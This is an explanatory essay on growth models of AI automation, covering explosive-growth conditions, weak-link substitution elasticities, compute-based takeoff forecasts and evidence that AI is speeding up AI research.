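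The theories do better on outcomes that their builders did not set by hand. Hansen and Prescott's theory implies that land becomes less important as growth speeds up. The English estimates are consistent with this, although economists already knew that agriculture had shrunk. Galor and Weil's account implies that demand for education drives the fall in births, a claim economists still dispute.

Neither theory helps predict whether another transition is coming. Both end in steady growth because they were designed to reproduce the modern economy. A modeler could add a third technology to Hansen and Prescott's model, unused at first like the second, and produce a second industrial revolution on any chosen date.

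## Do growth models predict an explosion if machines can do all work?

Higher output stopped speeding up growth when richer families began to have fewer children. If machines could do every job, higher output could again increase the supply of labour. A company with money to spend could build more workers and researchers instead of waiting twenty years for parents to raise them.

### Robots that build robots

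In a simple model, an economy has K robots, each of which can build A new robots a year or make other goods of the same value. The owners devote a share s of this output to new robots and consume the rest. They gain s·A·K robots a year, so the number of robots grows at a rate of sA. With 1,000 robots, A at 0.5 and s at 20%, the owners add 100 robots in the first year, or 10%. The next year they have 1,100 robots and add 110, which is again 10%.

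If robots don't need human operators, doubling their number doubles output, at least until land or materials run short. Machines that need operators have diminishing returns. When a factory buys a second machine for each worker, the workers have to divide their time between the two, so output less than doubles.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that a slight extension of the growth model taught to undergraduates can produce explosive growth for this reason. They answer their title's question with "probably not", but say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10% a year.

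Growth of 10% a year is very fast, but it's still exponential, and it accelerates only if A rises. If engineers improve the robots so that A rises by 2% a year, growth reaches 20% a year after 35 years and 40% after 70. The growth rate has no upper limit in this model, but output remains finite at every date.

### When machines also do the research

To get infinite output by a fixed date, the robots also have to improve A. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examined what happens when machines take over the production of ideas as well as goods. A simple version uses the research equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, with robots as the researchers:

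dA/dt = c·K·A^φ

Here c reflects how many of the robots do research and how good they are at it. As before, φ is negative if past discoveries make new ones harder to find. The number of robots still grows according to dK/dt = s·A·K. Dividing this equation by the one for A gives dK/dA = (s/c)·A^(1−φ). Integrating shows that, after an initial adjustment, K is close to s·A^(2−φ) / (c·(2−φ)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

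dA/dt = s·A² / (2−φ)

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect of 1. Suppose A starts at 0.5, s is 20% and φ is −2, which is Jones's estimate for the US economy. A then grows by 2.5% a year at first and reaches infinity after 40 years. If φ were −8, which would make research far harder, A would grow by 1% a year at first and reach infinity after 100 years. So when robots do all the work, harder research delays the explosion but can't prevent it.

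The result is different when people still do some of the work. Suppose output is A·K^α and new ideas arrive at a rate of c·K^β·A^φ, with a fixed number of people supplying the rest of the labour. The exponents α and β run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of production and research machines do. Growth then explodes if

β > (1−α)·(1−φ)

To see why, suppose the number of machines grows at a steady rate g. Because the number of people is fixed, output keeps up with the machines only if A grows at (1−α)·g. Research makes A grow at β·g / (1−φ). Growth accelerates if this rate is higher than the required one and slows down if it is lower. If it is lower, further automation gives a temporary boost, and can also raise long-run growth if the human population is growing.

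If φ is −2 and machines do a third of production, the right-hand side is 2. Since β can't exceed 1, even completely automating research wouldn't cause an explosion unless machines also did more than two-thirds of production. If φ is 0 instead, the right-hand side falls to two-thirds, and automating most research would be enough without any further automation of production. So whether automating research is enough by itself depends on φ, which economists have trouble estimating.

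In a 2021 report, Davidson argued that sufficiently capable AI would restore the old feedback from output to ideas, with AI systems in place of extra people. He found that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour, including models built without AI in mind. He concluded that economics provides no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. This modest conclusion depends on AI being able to replace people almost everywhere.

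Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and slow adoption. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how soon physical bottlenecks would matter.

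Research in one field can also speed up research in another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let programmers test more software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of such fields. In the model, technological progress spreads between fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

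If φ is −2, as in Jones's figures for the US economy, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only a third of a doubling. For growth to explode, each doubling of technology must therefore lead to more than three doublings of research effort. An AI system that becomes twice as efficient can do the work of twice as many researchers, which provides one doubling. The rest would have to come from better chips, greater output and progress elsewhere, unless ideas in software are easier to find than in the economy as a whole.

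In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields lead to infinite output within six years. They based the simulation on recent AI progress, which has been much faster than progress in most industries. The forecast therefore depends on that pace continuing after the easy improvements are gone, and on researchers having enough computing power for their experiments. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough.

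### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Aghion and colleagues warned that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." They drew on the economist William Baumol's observation that some services hardly become more productive while the rest of the economy advances. Playing a string quartet still takes four players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to rise with everyone else's.

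Economists represent this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two tasks that initially cost the same amount, it is

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace the other. If the relative price of a task falls by 1%, producers use σ% more of it relative to the other task.

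Suppose a clinic has to read scans and treat patients, and both quantities start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then reads many more scans while the number of treatments stays the same. The table shows the clinic's output.

| σ | Ten times as many scans | A thousand times as many | Unlimited scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | No limit |

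With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase raises output by 82%, and all further improvements in scanning combined add only another 10%. By then scans are so plentiful that they account for only 9% of the value of the clinic's work, down from 50%, and treatment is the weak link. When σ is 1 or more, there are no weak links, because enough scans can make up for any shortage of treatment.

The calculation of the threshold for explosive growth assumed that σ was 1, so whether the true value is lower is one of the most important questions in this debate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point to computers as evidence that it is. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers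 could easily replace everything else, this share should have risen as they got cheaper.

Economists have also estimated σ between capital and labour in general. One survey suggests an average of 0.3, while recent studies found values from 0.4 to 0.7. Firms can respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks as well as by using more of them on old ones, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds on σ between tasks, for which they use 0.3.

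They also derive a formula for the effect of unlimited automation. If the tasks that machines take over account for a share v of spending, and machines then do unlimited amounts of them, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−v))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Tasks that people could do remotely on a computer account for perhaps a third of output. Unlimited work of this kind would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than threefold if σ is 0.75.

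These are one-time gains that assume everything else stays constant. In reality, former office workers could move to the tasks that machines can't do, and unlimited scientists would presumably invent new technologies. Jones and Tonetti describe the calculations as warm-up exercises.

A low value of σ also implies that a failure in some tasks lowers output far more than a comparable improvement raises it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) cites an example from Jones and Tonetti involving tasks worth 1% of output. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68%. The CES formula gives these results when σ is 0.2. A 68% fall may be realistic for the first days after a payment system or power grid fails, but over a few years people would find ways around the problem. Substitution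 usually gets easier with time, so a σ that fits a sudden breakdown is probably too low for a forecast covering decades.

### How much past growth came from machines?

Jones and Tonetti's main contribution is to measure past automation and use the results to simulate the future. In their model, an industry's output depends on a fixed set of essential tasks, and either a worker or a machine can do each one. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $10 an hour and packs 20 boxes in that time, while a worker costs $30 an hour and packs 30. The machine costs 50 cents a box and the worker a dollar, so the firm uses the machine.

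Firms switch at the point where the two costs become equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as

productivity growth = general progress + (machines' share of income × machines' lead)

Productivity here means total factor productivity. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than workers do at theirs. General progress includes workers' own improvement and everything else, such as better products. For US private business since 1950, the formula gives −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6), or about 1.2% a year. Machines getting better and taking over more tasks therefore accounts for all the growth.

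The table gives their results by sector. The last column shows an estimate of how much productivity growth each sector would have lost if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for new tasks after the first year.

| Sector | Productivity growth a year | Share of workers' remaining tasks automated each year | Machines' lead (percentage points, at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
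|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

Weak links make the loss for private business so large. If firms had mechanised nothing new since 1950, their machines would have become extremely good at tasks that mattered less and less. Machines' share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%.

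No statistical agency records which tasks are automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. According to these estimates, US businesses had automated 33% of tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

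The results are very sensitive to these estimates. If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and in software it would become negative. Changing σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, at least 57% of growth in private business still depends on new automation. The calculation also assumes that firms usually automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as walking.

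### Two futures from one model

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Better ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so produce more ideas. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 and assume the population grows by 1% a year.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. The 2060 figure varies slightly between versions. It was 19% in the January draft, which also had income 4% above trend by 2040, and 15% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May (Jones, 2026).

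In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a faster version in the May slides, growth reaches 13% by about 2040. But both versions begin in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual trend. The simulation is therefore best understood as showing what would happen once the whole economy begins to resemble the computer industry, whenever that may be.

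Each simulation has three possible endings. If machines eventually do every task, output becomes infinite at a fixed date. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume workers improve. In the third ending, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then depends on the total strength of the feedback, which they call Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

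Φ·n / (1−Φ)

where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With 1% population growth, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, which the economy takes well over a century to approach.

That prediction is fragile. The feedback was strong enough for an explosion in the January draft but slightly too weak in the March draft. In the March draft's rough formula, which uses past data, Φ is 0.5% plus 1.43 times the automation rate, all divided by 3%. Φ is just below 1 at the estimated automation rate of 1.7% a year, and would be 1 at 1.75%. ChatGPT's estimates can't be accurate to a twentieth of a percentage point, so they can't show whether Φ is below 1. The 19% also requires the population to grow by 1% a year forever, but demographers expect it to peak this century. With no population growth, the formula for long-run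 growth gives zero.

The forecast for the next few decades is more robust than this, because the paths to the three endings look almost the same at first. If AI continues the pattern of private business, they are indistinguishable for 75 years, so someone watching growth figures in 2080 would not know whether the economy was heading for an explosion or stagnation.

### Would general-purpose machines break the pattern?

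*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists taking weak links more seriously. But people who accept Jones and Tonetti's model can still disagree with its forecasts.

One objection is that past machines are a poor guide to future ones. Engineers had to design a separate machine for nearly every task they automated, because a machine built for one task, such as a combine harvester, couldn't do others. A system that can learn most tasks could automate them without waiting for engineers to design a machine for each. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI crossed this threshold about a decade ago but had not yet spread far enough to affect Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

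Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The forecast assumes that robots will match a typical person at general work by around the end of this decade. The post's evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, and it assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern.

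Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt this objection. Jones notes that people still do most of the world's driving, more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US military in 2005. But for most of that time, engineers were building specialised driving systems, so their experience doesn't show how quickly a general-purpose machine would spread.

Another reply, which follows from the model itself, is that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the slow tasks. Weak links slow growth when workers, who improve slowly, have to do some of the essential tasks. If machines do all of them, every task improves quickly, and the economy behaves like the economy of robots that build robots. On this view, the important quantity is the speed of automation, and a low σ matters only until automation is complete.

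The argument is sound for tasks that machines can do, but inputs other than labour can also be essential. Bayesian Investor expects weak links such as energy to remain after 2030. People may also prefer a human waiter, teacher or musician even when a machine could do the job. Moll and Imas point out that growth can't reach double digits if people spend most of their money on goods that still involve human work or scarce materials.

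Moll and Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think it would require several conditions to hold at once: spending on what machines produce stays high, automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, firms invest and find buyers, AI doesn't cause destructive cyber incidents, and automated research produces an explosion in technology. This may be too strict, since very fast automation could produce double-digit growth for a few years without an explosion in technology.

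They consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline. At 4.7%, income doubles in 15 years, which they say would already be a massive change. At 16.6%, it would rise tenfold in the same period. They suggest deciding how rich people could plausibly be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from that, because high growth rates sound less extraordinary than the incomes they lead to.

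### How fast could machines copy themselves?

The robot model doesn't determine how large A could be. The ratio of capital to output in today's economy gives a rough starting point. Jones and Tonetti set the value of buildings and machines at 2.5 times a year's output, so a dollar of capital helps produce 40 cents of output a year. About 5% of capital wears out each year, and people invest about 20% of output.

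If machines did all the work with the same output per dollar of capital, the economy would grow by (0.2 × 40%) − 5%, or 3% a year. Complete automation would raise growth by only about a percentage point. Reaching 30% a year would require people to invest 87.5% of output, or machines to become more than four times as productive, enough for a machine to produce its own value in about seven months. Keeping output at 40 cents per dollar of capital would require robots to be cheap as well as capable, because human workers now help produce that output. But robots could also use factories that now stand empty at night.

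Energy doesn't seem to rule out such speeds. In sunny places, a solar panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as went into making it. If all this energy went into making more panels, and energy were the only constraint, the number of panels would double about every eight months. Bacteria in ideal conditions double in about twenty minutes, so physics allows complicated structures to copy themselves far faster than factories do. But bacteria assemble themselves from nutrients in the surrounding liquid, whereas a robot economy would need mines, refineries and chip factories. The slowest of these to build could limit how fast the whole economy grows.

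The supply of energy also puts a physical limit on the size of the economy. People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 460 years to equal all of that sunlight. At 30% a year it would take 35 years, and if energy use doubled annually it would take 13. More efficient machines could raise output without using more energy, and solar panels in space could collect sunlight that misses the Earth. Still, explosive growth on Earth could last for only a few decades unless output grew much faster than energy use. In 35 years, though, 30% annual growth would multiply output nearly 10,000-fold.

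### Where the dates come from

In these models, growth explodes if machines can do all production and research, even when ideas get much harder to find. If people remain essential for a few tasks, growth eventually slows, no matter what machines do in other tasks. The models make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the difference with Jones over growth rates to when robots will be able to do general work, which one puts at about 2030 and the other in the 2040s or later.

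But neither date comes from growth theory, because Jones and Tonetti assume that future automation will resemble past automation either in business generally or in the computer industry. A robotics engineer may have better evidence about which is more likely. Moll has publicly bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If he wins, the reason could still be slow automation, weak links or a lack of investment.

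## What does the record imply if computing power is the input?

Growth theory can't supply a date for the automation of most work, so many forecasters use trends in computing power, or compute, to look for one. Developers make modern AI models by training neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and every adjustment takes computation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, relies on the finding that simple functions of compute predict the performance of these models remarkably well. No comparable function links gross world product (GWP) to what machines can do. World output could double because people built more houses, whereas doubling the compute used to train AI affects AI fairly directly.

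### Effective compute

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, one piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. *GATE* uses the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and can perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or 10^18 a year for each dollar. But two developers who perform the same number of operations can get very different results if one of them has better algorithms. Effective compute therefore multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms:

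effective compute = spending × H × S

H is the number of operations per dollar, and S is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in some starting year. If programmers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, S doubles, and so does the effective compute of every chip already in use. A better chip design raises H only for chips that people buy from then on.

The table compares growth in H and S with growth in population and output. The hardware figure is an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson used in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). The last three rows are rival estimates for algorithms.

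| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World population, 2019 | 1.1% | 63 years |
| GWP, 2019 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Operations per dollar of hardware | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2012–2023 models | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2025 estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, developers catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

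At the sixfold rate, algorithmic efficiency doubles about 60 times in the period that world output takes to double once.

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They needed a measure of capability that worked for both old and new models. A single test wouldn't do, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, using the formula

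score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 2 and the model is one unit better than that, it scores 88%. Many models took several of the same tests, so the formula can place all of them on one scale. The scale uses no information about dates or compute, yet the capability of the best models rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. With such a scale, researchers can estimate how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same capability.

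Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reach a given level of capability with the least compute, including those from developers who are catching up with the leaders. The older threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

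Estimates that agree can still mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that each find compute needs halving every six to eight months. Two measure the compute needed to train a model, while the third measures the cost of running a trained one, which fell mainly because developers used large models to teach small ones. A forecaster who wants to know when leading models will reach a new level of performance should not use a rate for how quickly old levels get cheaper.

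### Davidson's feedback loop

Earlier compute-based forecasts started from a guess about how much compute human-level AI would need, projected available compute from steady trends in hardware, algorithms and spending, and found the date when it would reach that amount. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI affects those trends. More spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of cognitive tasks. This makes AI more valuable and so attracts more spending. AI also does some of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute cheaper, and the cycle repeats.

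The incentive to invest could be very large. World output was about $100 trillion, and about half of it paid for human labour, so AI that could do a fifth of that work would be worth some $10 trillion a year. Davidson put annual spending on research into chips and AI software at about $120 billion.

He measures a "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year,

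years of takeoff = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Davidson thought that effective compute in training would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take 5.7 years to close at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. A three-year takeoff would require about 22-fold growth a year.

The growth rate depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff, AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The speedup then grows, and in his simulations automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

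The size of the gap is much harder to estimate. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Training a model three times as large, with three times as much data, takes roughly ten times as much compute, so the gap could be as small as tenfold. But this treats intelligence as a single quantity, and machines may be far better at some tasks than at others. People have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that were far from able to automate the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's tasks decades before it can do them all.

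If AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. He warned that further arguments could easily change these figures. They also depend on how hard such AI is to build. His median estimate was that building it would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10^31, his probability of a takeoff shorter than three years rose to about 70%.

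### From a forecast to an economic model

*GATE* puts a similar loop into a full model of the economy, in which part of output goes back into AI. Chips and algorithms each have a research equation of the kind used in semi-endogenous growth theory, and both approach physical limits. Buying chips faster raises their price because factories and suppliers need time to expand. These delays matter for the takeoff calculation, which assumes that a developer with enough money can buy as much compute as it wants.

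In *GATE*, developers can also trade compute used in training for compute used afterwards, when the AI system is working on a problem. A chess program plays better if it has longer to search, and a language model can write many answers and choose the best. In one of *GATE*'s examples, a hundredfold increase in the compute used per task is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. This trade has limits, because a small model can't solve a sufficiently hard problem no matter how long it runs.

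Users of *GATE* choose most of its important settings, including how much effective compute would automate everything. An imaginary planner chooses investment in the model to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows the future. The results therefore show how much investment would be worthwhile under the chosen assumptions, and companies may invest a very different amount. The model leaves out the supply of training data and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

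### AI begins to speed up AI research

Events since 2023 provide some evidence about the feedback loop. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that capability scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

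This is slightly more than Davidson expected at the start of takeoff, but the comparison is rough because his figure is for the speed of research and METR's is for test scores at one company. No one has a reliable measure of whether AI could now readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, either. The finding does support his view that AI would speed up AI research before it transformed the rest of the economy.

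Human researchers still direct the work. AI agents make progress on narrow research tasks where success is easy to check, but they do much worse on open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

In Davidson's loop, AI takes over research gradually, so it can speed up research without being able to do all of it. An AI that writes and debugs experiments can make researchers much faster even if its own research ideas are poor. How long the acceleration lasts depends on whether AI eventually takes over the remaining work.

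### Does compute track capability?

The size of training runs may not measure progress well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation these models took. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

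A compute-based forecast depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, then 10^26 operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 algorithms. If they have improved sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10^30. The two estimates differ by a factor of 64, so a forecaster who knew the raw compute exactly would still be very unsure how close its 2020 equivalent was to Davidson's 10^36.

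One way to avoid this problem is to measure what training achieves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It reflects both compute and algorithms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November 2026 and proposed using them to pace the development of AI. Kaplan replied that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A Chinese news report on his reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

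| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o1 or o3. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Someone who followed only pretraining would have missed this acceleration.

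Effective compute can include reinforcement learning if S counts every improvement that raises capability. S is then a residual, like total factor productivity, made up of whatever progress raw compute doesn't explain. Effective compute defined this way always fits the past, but it predicts the future only if S keeps growing at a predictable rate, and S has lately accounted for most of the progress.

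Compute matters even when training runs stay small, because researchers need it to test ideas. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The amount of compute a company uses for experiments may therefore be a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest training run, but companies rarely publish how much they use for experiments.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

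AI could provide millions of extra researchers long before anyone could build millions of extra chips. If researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, better algorithms alone could produce an explosion in AI capabilities. Otherwise, the shortage of compute would limit progress even with many more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

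dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, θ is a constant, and φ and λ have the same meanings as in Jones's research equation. F combines the two inputs with an elasticity of substitution σ. Once AI can do everything a researcher does, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

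| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + λ × (labour's share) > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, extra researchers can raise F only up to a limit set by the fixed supply of compute. Growth then explodes only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have produced an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible. With Jones's φ of −2 for the US economy and λ at most 1, no value of σ would allow an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, so ideas would have to be easier to find in AI software than in the US economy as a whole.

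Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price leads a company to use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Compute got cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

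The next table uses the CES formula to show what these values imply. Labour and compute start with equal shares of the research budget, and compute stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that Epoch AI has used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, as a guide. The first row uses 0.1 to represent an elasticity close to zero.

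| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Even a limit of five could allow a large burst of progress. If λ were 1, five times the research effort would at first make algorithms improve five times as fast, so a sixfold gain each year would become 6^5, or nearly 8,000-fold. Progress would slow as ideas became harder to find, but even a few months close to that pace would matter a great deal.

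The data can't settle which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and estimated several of the inputs. Based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the version with large experiments, this assumption fixes the number of experiments a company can run, so the result could be badly wrong. Ho and Whitfill later concluded that the whole debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and called for experiments. One could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress.

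*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed for development doubled each year. Yet about half of the 36 would still have been possible if every developer had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Many useful ideas evidently take little compute to test, although the most valuable ones may take more.

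Some algorithms also become more valuable as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines whether this makes past progress a poor guide to a period with a fixed supply of chips. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But if it had trained the new model with only 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might have matched it with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The second figure is the right one for a period in which compute doesn't grow. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small because companies compare models every few months. Over a decade in which training runs grew a thousandfold, it could be much larger.

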